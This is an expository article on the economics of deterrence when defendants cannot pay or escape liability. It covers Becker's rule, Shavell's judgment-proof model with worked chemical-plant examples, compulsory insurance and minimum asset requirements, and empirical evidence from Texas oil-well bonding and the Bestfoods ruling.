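# Deterrence and punishment when the defendant cannot pay or is too powerful to prosecute

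## How liability and punishment deter, and where their reach ends

Deterrence means preventing harm by threatening liability or punishment for causing it. A factory owner who expects to pay for a chemical spill has a reason to maintain the tanks, and a bank that expects prosecution for money laundering has a reason to check its customers. Writers on law have analysed such threats since the eighteenth century, and economists have modelled them formally since the late 1960s. In these models, a party weighs what it gains from a harmful or risky act against what it expects to lose in court.

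The threat deters only if someone can carry it out. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court could order. Other defendants have the money but stay out of the courts' reach, or are so large that prosecutors hesitate to charge them. These are all limits on enforcement capacity, meaning what courts, prosecutors and regulators can detect, prove, impose and collect in practice. The limits are old, but they now also apply to AI systems and to the companies that train advanced AI models, whose products might do more damage than any company could pay for.

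### Deterrence and the other aims of a sanction

Suppose a company causes $10m of damage by dumping waste, and the authorities trace such dumping one time in ten. How much the company should pay depends on the purpose of the payment.

Compensation requires paying the victims $10m. Retribution requires a penalty that fits the gravity of the wrong. The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that this penalty does not depend on the odds of detection. Incapacitation means preventing the company from doing it again, for instance by revoking its licence. For a person, the usual means is prison, which on their account makes sense as long as the harm the person would do outside exceeds the cost of confinement. Deterrence concerns the next company deciding whether to dump. That company expects to get away with it nine times in ten, so a $10m bill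 will do little to deter it.

Polinsky and Shavell note that people are deterred only by the odds and penalties they perceive, so a regulator that raises its detection rate from 10% to 15% may see little change in behavior until people learn of the increase.

### Liability rules, fines and criminal charges

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, where care means any spending or effort that makes harm less likely or less severe. Negligence is the dominant rule, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

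Suppose a plant has a 10% chance each year of an accident that does $10m of harm, and a maintenance programme costing $400,000 a year would halve that risk. The programme prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year, more than it costs. Under strict liability, the owner pays an average of $900,000 a year for maintenance and the remaining accidents, compared with $1m without the programme. Under negligence, an owner who runs the programme is not liable for the remaining accidents and pays only $400,000, compared with an average of $1m without it. An owner who can pay therefore chooses the programme under either rule.

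The rules differ in their effect on the activity level, meaning whether and how much a party engages in a risky activity at all. Suppose the plant earns $600,000 a year before the costs of care and accidents. Those costs total $900,000 even when the plant is well maintained, so running it is a net loss to society. A strictly liable owner would shut it, but an owner under the negligence rule would keep it open and make $200,000, because others bear the cost of the accidents that careful operation does not prevent. Shavell's general result is that negligence produces the right level of care but too much of the activity.

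Ordinary damages equal the victim's loss. Punitive damages are an extra amount that a court awards to punish or deter, usually for outrageous conduct. Economists tend to favor a different test. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Polinsky and Shavell argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

A fine goes to the state, and no victim has to sue for it. That makes fines useful where victims cannot tell who injured them.

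Under US federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A court can fine the company or put it on probation, but it can imprison someone only if prosecutors also charge individuals. Polinsky and Shavell see a case for charging individuals even when the company can pay in full, because an employer can only dock pay or dismiss, and those threats may be too weak to stop an employee from, say, rigging bids.

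### Becker's rule

The modern theory starts from an essay that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by obeying it. If conviction is certain and costs nothing to obtain, a fine equal to the harm is then the right one, as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, derived: the offender goes ahead only when the gain exceeds the damage. If conviction is uncertain, the fine has to be larger. Polinsky and Shavell write the rule as

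f = h / p

where f is the fine, h the harm and p the probability of detection and punishment. Put the other way round, the expected sanction, p times f, should equal the harm. They trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

If the company that dumps waste causes $10m of harm and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must be $100m for the expected fine to equal the harm. A company that would save $4m by dumping then faces an expected fine of $10m, so it doesn't dump. But if it has only $30m, the court can take no more than that, so the expected fine drops to $3m and dumping becomes profitable. The company could pay for the actual harm three times over and is judgment-proof only against the multiplied fine. As the chance of detection falls, the required fine rises, and more defendants are unable to pay it.

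Better detection would help, but the authorities would have to catch this company one time in three to bring the expected sanction back to $10m. Becker argued that fines alone cannot suffice when harm exceeds the offender's resources, which is how he explained the use of prison for serious crimes. Polinsky and Shavell add that the authorities should take all the offender's money before using prison, because a fine transfers wealth while prison uses it up. In their basic model, the best expected sanction is somewhat below the harm, because inspectors cost money and the last violators whom extra inspectors would deter gain almost as much as the harm they cause.

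Courts may be unable to apply the full multiplier even to a rich defendant. The US Supreme Court has set a rough ceiling on punitive damages of ten times compensatory damages, which Calandrillo (2012) argues makes no economic sense. With compensatory damages included, the total award can reach eleven times the harm. That is enough for the dumping case, but if the chance of liability were 5%, the formula would give $200m and the ceiling would limit the total to $110m.

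### Escape and insolvency

The dumping company usually escapes, and when it does not, it pays less than a third of the fine. Summers, in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), used "disappearing defendant" for both failures, and for two decades most economists treated them as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, separated them and used the term only for escape. Their definition includes defendants who are easy to find, if victims cannot prove what caused an illness decades after exposure, the time limit for suing has passed, or a suit would cost more than it could win.

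Escape shrinks every expected payment by the same proportion. Insolvency leaves small payments alone and cuts large ones off at a ceiling.

Suppose an oil terminal has a 10% risk of a spill, and containment equipment costing $1m would reduce the damage from $100m to $40m, an expected saving of $6m. A rich owner with only a 30% chance of facing judgment saves 30% of that, or $1.8m, and buys the equipment. An owner who is certain to face judgment but has only $30m would lose everything in a spill with or without the equipment, so it saves this owner nothing. Even an owner with $45m, who could pay for the smaller spill in full, does better without the equipment. Going without it costs $4.5m on average (10% of $45m), while buying it costs $5m ($1m plus 10% of $40m). Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that where care affects only the size of the harm, a judgment-proof party takes either the right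 amount of care or none.

Insolvency and escape from liability have the same effect on an owner's care when care changes only the chance of an accident and spending on it does not reduce the money available for damages. An owner with $3m who might cause $10m of harm then behaves like a rich owner with a 30% chance of being held liable. Early writers modelled this case. If spending on care does reduce the money available for damages, an owner close to insolvency can even spend too much on care, because victims would otherwise take that money after an accident. Shavell doubts that this happens when accidents are rare.

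Escape from liability also weakens an advantage that economists had credited to the negligence rule. In the plant example, if half of all victims never sue, a strictly liable owner expects to pay $650,000 with the $400,000 maintenance programme and $500,000 without it, and so drops it. Under negligence, the owner expects to pay $400,000 with the programme and $500,000 without it, and so keeps it. But a negligent defendant can often defeat a claim by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. When Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan include this defence in the model, an owner without the programme is liable only for the accidents it would have prevented. The expected cost of that liability is $250,000, so the owner drops the programme under negligence too.

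Escaping liability and being unable to pay need different remedies. Multiplying damages makes up for the chance that a defendant escapes liability, provided the defendant can pay the larger sum. It does not increase what can be collected from a defendant who has already lost everything.

### Where enforcement runs out

Insolvency can be deliberate. A company may keep few assets in the business that carries the risk, or move them once claims appear. Polinsky and Shavell mention hoarded cash, transfers to relatives or related legal entities, and offshore accounts. They would apply the multiplier here too, setting the penalty for concealing wealth at the unpaid fine divided by the chance of an audit. This helps when an audit finds money the court can seize, but does little when the money is in plain view and no court can seize it.

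A legislature can make a rich company effectively judgment-proof by setting a low maximum penalty. If the law allowed a fine of at most $1m for the dumping, a 10% chance of detection would make the expected sanction $100,000, whether the company had $30m or $300bn. On Becker's reasoning, the right fine depends on the harm and the cost of enforcement, not the offender's wealth, so critics who call a fine trivial beside a company's revenue are often making the wrong comparison. A maximum is too low when it is less than the harm divided by the chance of detection. This happens more often with large companies because they can do more harm.

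Other obstacles lower the probability of a sanction. The culprit may stay hidden, or be known but live in a country that will not extradite. The defendant may also have more lawyers and a better grasp of the technology than the agency that has to prove the case. Becker expected high earners who face prison to spend more on planning, lawyers, appeals and bribes, because a prison term costs them more. Raising a sanction can therefore reduce the chance of imposing it. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this link, though their basic model leaves it out.

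Prosecutors sometimes hold back even when they could win. A convicted company can lose its licence or its contracts, and employees who did nothing wrong can lose their jobs as a result. Lawyers call such damage collateral consequences. Prosecutors who fear it can offer the company an agreement. Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), they file a charge but later drop it if the company pays and meets set terms. Under a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), they do not prosecute as long as the company keeps similar terms.

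Polinsky and Shavell argue that settlements of any kind weaken deterrence, because a defendant settles only if it expects trial to be worse. The state may be able to restore the lost deterrence by raising the sanctions at trial, but this works poorly against a company that doubts prosecutors would ever risk convicting it.

If a disaster brought down the government or killed most of the people who might sue, no court would hear the case, and the expected sanction would be zero however large the legal penalty. The only effective threat would be one that the authorities could carry out against the risky conduct itself, before the disaster happened.

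Some defendants also have nothing left to lose. A company days from closing may gain from one more gamble and pay nothing extra if it fails. Someone who already faces the maximum sentence has no legal reason to stop at the first offence, which economists call the problem of marginal deterrence. Incapacitation is still available in such cases because it does not depend on the defendant responding to threats.

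## Shavell's model of an injurer who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how owners' behavior changes as their assets fall below the harm they might cause. Summers had modelled part of the problem three years earlier, for owners who are indifferent to risk and cannot buy insurance. Shavell added insurance and separated the choice of how carefully to run a risky activity from the choice of whether to run it at all. His examples included nightclub fires, drugs with harmful side effects, oil spills and releases of radioactive material.

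### Care under strict liability

The model has four quantities. The owner chooses a level of care, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, but each further dollar of care reduces it by less. An accident causes harm h, and the owner has assets y, which are less than h. The efficient level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

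An owner with assets y can lose no more than y. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral owner, meaning one who looks only at average outcomes, therefore minimises

x + p(x)y

Each dollar of care now saves the owner less than it saves society, so the owner stops spending too early.

Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would do $1,000m of harm, and its probability is p(x) = 0.1e^(-x), where x is spending on care in millions of dollars. With no care the risk is 10%, and every $2.3m of care divides it by ten. Efficient care is $4.61m, which reduces the risk to 0.1% and the expected harm to $1m. Care and expected harm together total $5.61m.

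A firm with assets of $100m spends only $2.30m on care, which leaves a risk of 1%. One more dollar of care would prevent about ten dollars of expected harm but save the firm only one dollar, because the firm can pay for only a tenth of the damage. A firm with $10m or less spends nothing, because its first dollar of care would save it at most a dollar.

| Firm's assets | Care under strict liability | Accident risk | Firm's expected cost | Cost to society | Care under negligence |
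|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 0 | 10% | $1.00m | $100m | 0 |
| $100m | $2.30m | 1% | $3.30m | $12.30m | $2.30m |
| $300m | $3.40m | 0.33% | $4.40m | $6.73m | $3.40m |
| $400m | $3.69m | 0.25% | $4.69m | $6.19m | $4.61m |
| $1,000m | $4.61m | 0.1% | $5.61m | $5.61m | $4.61m |

The table shows accident risks and costs under strict liability. Most of the damage comes from the poorest firms. Raising a firm's assets from $10m to $100m cuts the cost to society by almost $88m, while raising them from $400m to $1,000m cuts it by less than $1m.

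### Care under negligence

Shavell sets the negligence standard at the efficient level, so a firm that spends $4.61m on care owes nothing after an accident. A firm that spends less is liable up to the limit of its assets, so if it doesn't plan to meet the standard, it chooses the same care as under strict liability.

The firm with $100m can meet the standard for $4.61m or fall short at an expected cost of $3.30m, so it falls short. For a firm with $400m, the expected cost of falling short is $4.69m, so it complies. Firms start to comply when their assets reach about $368m. Between that level and $1,000m, firms take full care under the negligence rule but not under strict liability, because a firm that meets the negligence standard owes nothing, whereas under strict liability more care only makes a payment less likely.

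This advantage depends on courts knowing the right level of care and measuring the firm's care correctly. At the chemical plant, it also disappears if the firm can argue that an accident would have happened anyway, because every firm with less than $1,000m then takes less care than the standard requires. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan analysed this defence. Shavell generally leaves it out of his models because, he argues, courts often lack the information to apply it.

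### Whether to run the plant at all

Suppose the plant is worth $5m to whoever runs it. Even with efficient care it would cost society $5.61m, so no one should run it. The firm with $100m expects to pay only $3.30m, so it runs the plant. With the care this firm takes, the plant costs society $12.30m, a net loss of $7.30m. Under strict liability, every firm with less than about $546m would also run the plant.

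Under negligence, even a firm with unlimited money would run the plant, since full care costs it only $4.61m. This is a familiar weakness of the rule, and insolvency adds to it by leading careless firms to run the plant too.

Shavell gives the example of an electric utility choosing how to generate power. It might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the utility itself could lose at most its $100m in assets.

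### Why poor firms decline insurance

Liability insurance could cover the part of the harm that firms' assets cannot, if firms bought enough of it. Shavell assumes that insurers charge a fair premium, equal to their expected payout.

If the firm with $100m bought insurance for the full $1,000m, nine-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If the insurer can observe the firm's care and sets the premium accordingly, the insured firm would spend $4.61m on care and $1m on the premium, a total of $5.61m. Its expected cost without insurance is $3.30m, so a risk-neutral firm declines the insurance. Shavell shows that this holds at any level of assets below the harm.

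A risk-averse owner, who will pay something to avoid uncertainty, may still buy liability insurance. Shavell finds that if the insurer can observe how much care the owner takes, the owner buys full cover when their assets are above a critical level and none when they are below it. For an owner whose satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, and who faces a fixed 0.1% risk of owing $1,000m, the critical level is about $500m. If insurers cannot observe care, the critical level is higher, and owners above it buy only partial cover.

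Under a negligence rule, nobody in the model buys insurance, because an owner who might gain from a policy would gain more by meeting the standard of care and escaping liability. Shavell notes that this would change if owners were unsure how courts would judge their care.

### Compulsory insurance

Now suppose the law requires every operator to carry full insurance. If the insurer can observe care, the firm's premium is its risk times $1,000m. The firm then has the same costs to minimise as society, so it would spend $4.61m on care if it operated. Care and the premium would together cost $5.61m, more than the $5m the plant is worth, so the firm rightly chooses not to operate.

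If the insurer cannot observe care, requiring insurance makes an accident more likely. The firm pays nothing after an accident, and no precaution lowers its premium, so it takes none. The risk rises to 10%, ten times what it would be without insurance. An insurer that expects this charges $100m, which would take everything the firm has.

Few firms would operate at that price, which is a second drawback of the requirement. Suppose the plant were worth $50m to its owner. Without insurance, the firm with $100m would run it at a cost to society of $12.30m, leaving a large net gain. Compulsory cover at $100m would close the plant.

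Shavell thinks insurers can often verify at low cost that a firm has installed a safety device, but may struggle to judge how well it trains its operators. He describes a utility with $200m that must carry a $1bn policy for a nuclear plant. Once insured, it might skip safety inspections or training that would not affect its premium, even if it might have paid for them with its own $200m at risk. Economists call this weakening of incentives moral hazard.

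### When care uses up the money for damages

Shavell treated care as effort, such as a driver's attentiveness, which is costly but leaves the owner's assets intact. Companies mostly pay for care in cash. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, worked out how such a firm can come to spend too much on care as well as too little. It can pay damages of at most y – x, so it minimises

x + p(x)(y – x)

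Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, describe the effect as a subsidy. If an accident would take all the firm's remaining money, each dollar spent on care leaves the firm one dollar less to lose. That dollar therefore costs the firm only 1 – p(x) on average, where p(x) is the probability of an accident.

Suppose a firm with $100m has a 60% chance of causing $95m of harm and could lower the chance to 50% by spending $10m. The precaution is wasteful, because it prevents only $9.5m of expected harm. But the firm buys it, because its expected total cost is $57m without the precaution (60% of $95m) and $55m with it ($10m plus half of the remaining $90m).

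That example depends on a very high chance of an accident. At the chemical plant, where a careful firm's risk is about 0.1%, the subsidy is tiny. Only firms with assets between about $1,003.6m and $1,004.6m would overspend, by at most about $1,000. The firm with $100m would spend $2.29m instead of $2.30m, still half of what it should spend. *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents* (van 't Veld and Hutchinson, 2009) also concludes that excess care requires quite specific assumptions and is probably too small to matter even when those assumptions hold.

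Legal costs can lead a very poor firm to take more care than a slightly richer one. Miceli and Segerson assume that a firm pays its own lawyers before its victims, so victims sue only if the firm's remaining money exceeds both sides' legal costs. Suppose those costs total $10m. A firm with $11m can make itself not worth suing by spending $1m on care, which is slightly less than the $1.08m it would expect to lose if it faced suits. A firm with $12m would have to spend $2m to do the same, so it accepts the risk of a suit and spends only about $0.24m on care.

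An injurer may also take too much of one kind of care because it takes too little of another. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, consider an owner who can buy one precaution that makes accidents less likely, such as a ship's radar, and another that makes them less harmful, such as lifeboats. Suppose lifeboats cost $1m and reduce the harm from a wreck from $500m to $80m, and spending on radar reduces the risk of a wreck by the same formula as care at the chemical plant. The best plan is to buy the lifeboats and spend $2.08m on radar, at a total expected cost of $4.08m.

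An owner with $100m could pay in full for a wreck that causes $80m of harm. But its own expected cost is lower, at $3.30m, if it skips the lifeboats and spends $2.30m on radar. Without lifeboats, a wreck would take all its assets, so it spends more than the efficient amount on avoiding one. A regulator who looked only at the radar would think the owner unusually careful, but the cost to society rises to $7.30m. This happens even if spending on precautions does not reduce the money available for damages.

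### When the size of the harm varies

In the chemical plant example, every accident does the same damage. In practice, harm varies, and a firm may be able to pay for a small accident but not for a large one. Suppose half of all accidents cause $50m of harm and half cause $150m. A firm with $100m in assets pays the full $50m after a small accident, but only $100m after a large one. It pays $75m per accident on average, while the average harm is $100m.

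Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, propose that courts charge the average harm after every accident, whatever the actual harm. As long as the firm's assets at least equal the average harm, it would then pay $100m each time and have the right incentive to prevent accidents. Punitive damages for the small accidents could have the same effect, but a court would need to know the firm's assets and the full range of possible harms to set them.

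Charging a firm the average harm is a mistake if the firm can influence how bad an accident is, because it would then gain nothing by limiting the damage. For those cases, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest favor a negligence rule with damages equal to the actual loss. If the average harm exceeds the firm's assets, as at the chemical plant, charging the average under strict liability cannot make the firm take full care. A negligence rule still can if the firm has enough assets, which for the plant means about $368m.

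### Other remedies

Shavell lists five remedies besides compulsory insurance. He finds a drawback in each and suggests that a combination would work best.

The first is to ban liability insurance. A risk-averse owner without cover has more to fear from an accident, so a ban should make the owner more careful if insurers cannot observe care. If insurers can observe care, a ban removes the premium that would have induced efficient care. A ban can also deter people from worthwhile activities, and it has no effect on a risk-neutral firm that would not have bought cover anyway. The Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently because it feared that insurance would weaken deterrence. Some Western countries also once prevented its sale, and insurers still cannot cover criminal fines.

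Another remedy is to let only firms with a minimum amount of assets operate. If the minimum for the chemical plant were $1,000m, every operator would take efficient care. But the rule would also exclude the firm with $100m. If the plant were worth $20m to that firm, society would gain from letting it operate despite its poor care. Shavell objects that an asset requirement excludes firms that could pay for the expected harm just because they could not pay for the worst case.

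The law can also extend liability to someone richer. Vicarious liability makes one party, such as an employer, pay for harm done by another it controls, such as an employee. Courts may also hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. If the firm with $100m had a parent with another $900m, the two would have the full $1,000m at stake. If the parent could observe the plant's operations, it would then insist that the plant spend $4.61m on care. Otherwise, it would be in the same position as the uninformed insurer.

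Shavell's later work also draws on other economists' studies of two unhelpful ways a lender or parent may respond to such liability. Lenders may charge the firm more to cover their exposure, which leaves the firm with less to lose. Liable parties may also keep their own capital low to limit what a court can take. It can therefore be better to make the second party liable for only part of the harm.

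Safety regulation controls care directly by making precautions a condition of operating. How well it works depends on how much the regulator knows about the activity. It also doesn't correct a firm's decision about whether to engage in the activity at all. Suppose a regulator requires the firm with $100m to spend $4.61m on care. The firm's expected liability falls to $0.10m, so running the plant costs it $4.71m in total. If the plant is worth $5m, the firm still opens it, although the cost to society is $5.61m.

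Shavell's last remedy is criminal penalties, although prison is costly to society. To give the managers of the firm with $100m an efficient incentive, the threat of prison would have to influence their decision as much as a further loss of $900m.

### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

In 1986 Shavell assumed that everyone could afford the premium for compulsory insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, dropped that assumption and compared the two requirements. He studied the form of compulsory insurance used in most of the statutes he examined, which requires an operator's cover and remaining assets to add up to a set amount. The state in this model cannot observe care, so it cannot regulate safety directly.

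A minimum asset requirement excludes the poorest operators, who take the least care and so are the most likely to do harm. It does not make the operators it lets in take more care. Shavell shows that some minimum is worthwhile only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when no one takes care ($100m for the chemical plant).

He also shows that the best minimum is always below the full harm. An operator whose assets are just below the harm already has almost the right incentives, so excluding it would prevent very little damage and would stop some worthwhile activity.

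When insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. A firm must own $1,000m to run the chemical plant under a $1,000m asset rule. Under an insurance rule of the same size, the firm with $100m can enter by buying about $901m of cover for a premium of about $0.9m. It then takes efficient care, because taking less would raise both its premium and its chance of losing its remaining assets.

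When insurers cannot observe care, either an asset requirement or an insurance requirement may be better, and Shavell gives an example of each. In the first, care makes no difference, and everyone who takes part has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and should stay out, while one-third would gain 15 and should take part. An asset requirement must be at least 50 to keep out the first group, since anyone with less expects to lose less than 5. But it also excludes people with assets below 50 who would gain 15. An insurance requirement of 100 costs everyone who takes part 10, so the first group stays out and anyone in the second group with assets of at least 10 can afford to take part.

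In the second example, care costs 2.49 and reduces the risk of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. Half the people have assets of 50 and half have 20. Those with 50 take care because it saves them an expected 2.50, but those with 20 would save only 1, so they do not. An asset requirement of 50 admits only the careful group. An insurance requirement would have to exceed 86 to keep the careless group out, and it would force the careful group to buy insurance too. Their premiums would leave them with less than 46.34 to lose, so care would save them less than 2.32, and they would stop taking it.

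Shavell calls this second effect premium-related moral hazard. It differs from the usual kind because an accident would bankrupt these people with or without insurance. They take less care only because they have already paid part of their assets to the insurer.

Requiring full insurance cover ruined incentives at the chemical plant because it left the firm with nothing to lose. If the firm may count its own money towards the $1,000m, that money remains at risk. If the insurer cannot observe the firm's care but predicts it correctly, the firm with $100m can meet the requirement for a premium of about $10.1m, and its spending on care falls only from $2.30m to $2.20m. That is still less than half the efficient level, but the firm now bears the full expected cost of operating and will not run a plant worth only $5m. This result depends on the insurer's expectations. An insurer that expected no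 care would charge $100m, which is all the firm has, and the firm would then have no reason to take care.

Both requirements suit some industries better than others. A company that can borrow against future profits can pay a premium that a poor individual couldn't, so compulsory insurance is less likely to exclude a worthwhile business. Shavell thinks both requirements tend to do harm when the likely victims are a company's own customers, because customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. He expects the best asset requirement to be higher when firms can raise more capital, since fewer will then have to leave the industry.

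Legislatures may adopt such requirements mainly to ensure that victims are compensated. Shavell considers lawsuits an unusually expensive way to do that, and cites a survey of the US tort system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid. He thinks the stronger reason for the requirements is their effect on who enters a risky business and how carefully they run it.

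## Texas oil wells: what happened when small operators had to post bonds

In 2002 Texas began requiring every oil and gas operator to put up financial security before renewing its licence. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to track how the rule changed the industry and its pollution. The study is one of the most direct tests of the judgment-proof problem, because the rule made firms responsible for damage they could previously have avoided paying for by going bankrupt.

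### How an operator leaves a well behind

When a well stops producing for good, its operator is supposed to plug (seal) it so that it cannot contaminate groundwater or leak methane. By then the well earns nothing, so operators tend to wait. An industry representative told Texas Public Radio (2025) that a better oil price might make an idle well worth reopening.

An operator that has already paid out its earnings may have little money left when it has to plug a well. If it goes bankrupt or lets its licence lapse, the well becomes an orphan, meaning that no solvent operator is responsible for it. Texas has first claim on an insolvent producer's assets, ahead even of secured lenders, but the state can recover little if the firm owns only exhausted wells.

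Many Texas operators were small enough for this to matter. In the study's online appendix, Boomhower counts 8,235 operators that produced oil or gas between 1996 and early 2002. A fifth had annual revenue below about $26,600, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05m. The small firms also tended to run the least productive sites.

Boomhower estimates that an average orphan well does about $119,900 of damage. Methane accounts for $2,300 of this and eventual plugging by the state for $8,600. The other $109,000 is the expected cost of groundwater contamination, which has a roughly 3% chance of happening and would cost about $4.3m if it did. He warns that these figures depend on strong assumptions. But even if the true damage were a quarter as large, it would exceed a year's revenue for the smallest operators.

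### The bond rule

Texas had required bonds from some operators since 1991. A law passed in June 2001 extended the requirement to all of them from March 2002. Under a bond, an insurer promises to pay the state if the operator fails to plug its wells. Operators could also deposit cash or provide a letter of credit, according to the oil and gas lawyer John McFarland, but most bought a "blanket" bond for all their wells. The legislature had set the bond amounts in 1991.

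Insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). A poor firm with a bad record therefore faced a higher premium than a solvent firm with a good one.

Operators had to post bonds when they renewed their annual licences, each in a month that the state regulator had assigned. In September 2002, for example, an operator with an April renewal already needed a bond, while one with a January renewal did not. Operators with different renewal months had similar output before the rule. Boomhower could therefore compare firms with and without bonds in the same month, when they faced the same oil price. For exits from the industry, he compared rates just before and just after March 2002.

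### Who left and who took over the wells

The rule raised the annual exit rate by 4.8 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. A comparison with Louisiana, which had no such change, gives an increase of 7.5 points. The table shows exit rates for firms that were already producing before 1997, with each year running from March to February.

| Operators by size | 2001 | 2002 (rule phased in) | 2003 |
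|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

More than a quarter of the smallest operators left in one year, while the largest left at almost the same rate as the year before. Exit rates then fell below their earlier levels, so the rule may have led some operators to leave sooner than they otherwise would have.

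Production by the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% when they became subject to the rule. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output in the three years before or after the phase-in. Much of the lost production moved to other firms. The smallest 60% of operators transferred 15.6% of their leases (the rights to produce from particular sites) during the phase-in year, compared with 9.0% in adjacent years. For their best leases, the rate rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. These transfers were concentrated in the renewal month and the two months before it, which is consistent with owners selling to avoid the bond.

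Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

### Abandoned wells, violations and blowouts

Firms that left the industry before the rule orphaned about 0.08 wells for each lease they operated, compared with about 0.025 for firms that left after posting bonds. Newly orphaned wells fell from about 16 a month to 3. In Boomhower's estimate that gives more weight to firms with more leases, the orphaning rate fell by 65%. He found no clear change among the largest fifth of firms.

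This comparison counts the wave of exits in 2002 in the "before" period because those firms left without posting bonds. It therefore shows how bonded firms behaved when they left. The rule could do little about wells that departing firms had already abandoned.

Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter after the legislature passed the law. The drop occurred among small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% with Louisiana as the comparison.

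The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exits. Half the blowout records lacked a permit number reliably linking them to an operator, so Boomhower used statewide monthly totals. He also measured the change in both blowouts and violations from June 2001, nine months before the new law required any firm to have a bond. Firms may have started preparing early, but this comparison separates the bond rule from other changes at the time less cleanly than the staggered renewals do. Boomhower checked the other oil and gas rules Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found mostly procedural changes that were unlikely to explain the results.

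### How the results compare with the theory

Shavell's model predicts that firms with the fewest assets to lose take too little care and run too many risky projects. The Texas results support both predictions. The bond requirement affected the smallest firms most, and it reduced both environmental damage and marginal production.

The requirement also resembled the form of compulsory insurance that reduces firms' care the least in the model. Operators needed cover for clean-up costs beyond their own assets, so their own money stayed at risk, and insurers could use past violations as a rough guide to how careful a firm was.

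According to the American Economic Association, firms took more care and many of the drillers with the worst records left the market. The results do not show how much each change contributed to the improvement. The distinction matters because a rule that only removes bad operators does little in an industry with few firms, none of which a government wants to close.

The study also cannot show whether the remaining firms spent the right amount on care, since Boomhower observed accidents and violations rather than safety budgets. Some of the firms that left may have done more good than harm. The price of a bond has to cover the insurer's cost of assessing the operator, so it can exceed the expected damage and drive out such a firm. The study cannot compare strict liability with negligence either, because Texas did not switch between them.

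### When parent companies became harder to sue

A US Supreme Court ruling allows the opposite test, because it reduced what some companies stood to lose. The 1980 federal law on toxic waste sites, often called Superfund, makes site owners and operators pay for the clean-up. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43m on average, which can exceed everything a subsidiary owns. Whether its parent company then had to pay varied by region.

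Federal appeals courts in some regions held a parent company liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere generally required grounds for piercing the corporate veil, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. A parent would be liable only if a court pierced the veil or if the parent had itself operated the polluting facility. Appointing a subsidiary's directors and approving its budget would not be enough.

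In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals, which help rule out company-wide decisions and changes in the use of a particular chemical as explanations.

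In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases to the ground rose by 5–9% at the affected plants relative to the others. Plants without a parent company showed no such increase, so a regional economic shock is an unlikely explanation. Akey and Appel also found no significant change in air or water pollution, which the Superfund law did little to regulate.

The increase came from subsidiaries with below-median credit scores. This fits the theory, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. The ruling may also have made subsidiaries less able to pay. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Akey and Appel suggest that parents may have left subsidiaries with less capital once a subsidiary's insolvency cost the parent less.

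Reduced pollution control seems to explain the extra releases better than increased production. Output and employment did not rise, but plants became 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points less likely to report changing their production process to reduce waste of a given chemical, compared with an average of about 5%. Reports of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules, did not decline. This would make sense if parent companies had become less willing to pay for new equipment. The evidence about spending is indirect, however, because the data record whether a plant took a step but not what it cost.

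In Texas, stronger liability reduced both harm and the amount of risky activity, while the Bestfoods ruling seems to have affected only how much care plants took. Akey and Appel point out that much of the cost of preventing ground pollution is fixed, so a plant that saves it has no reason to produce more.

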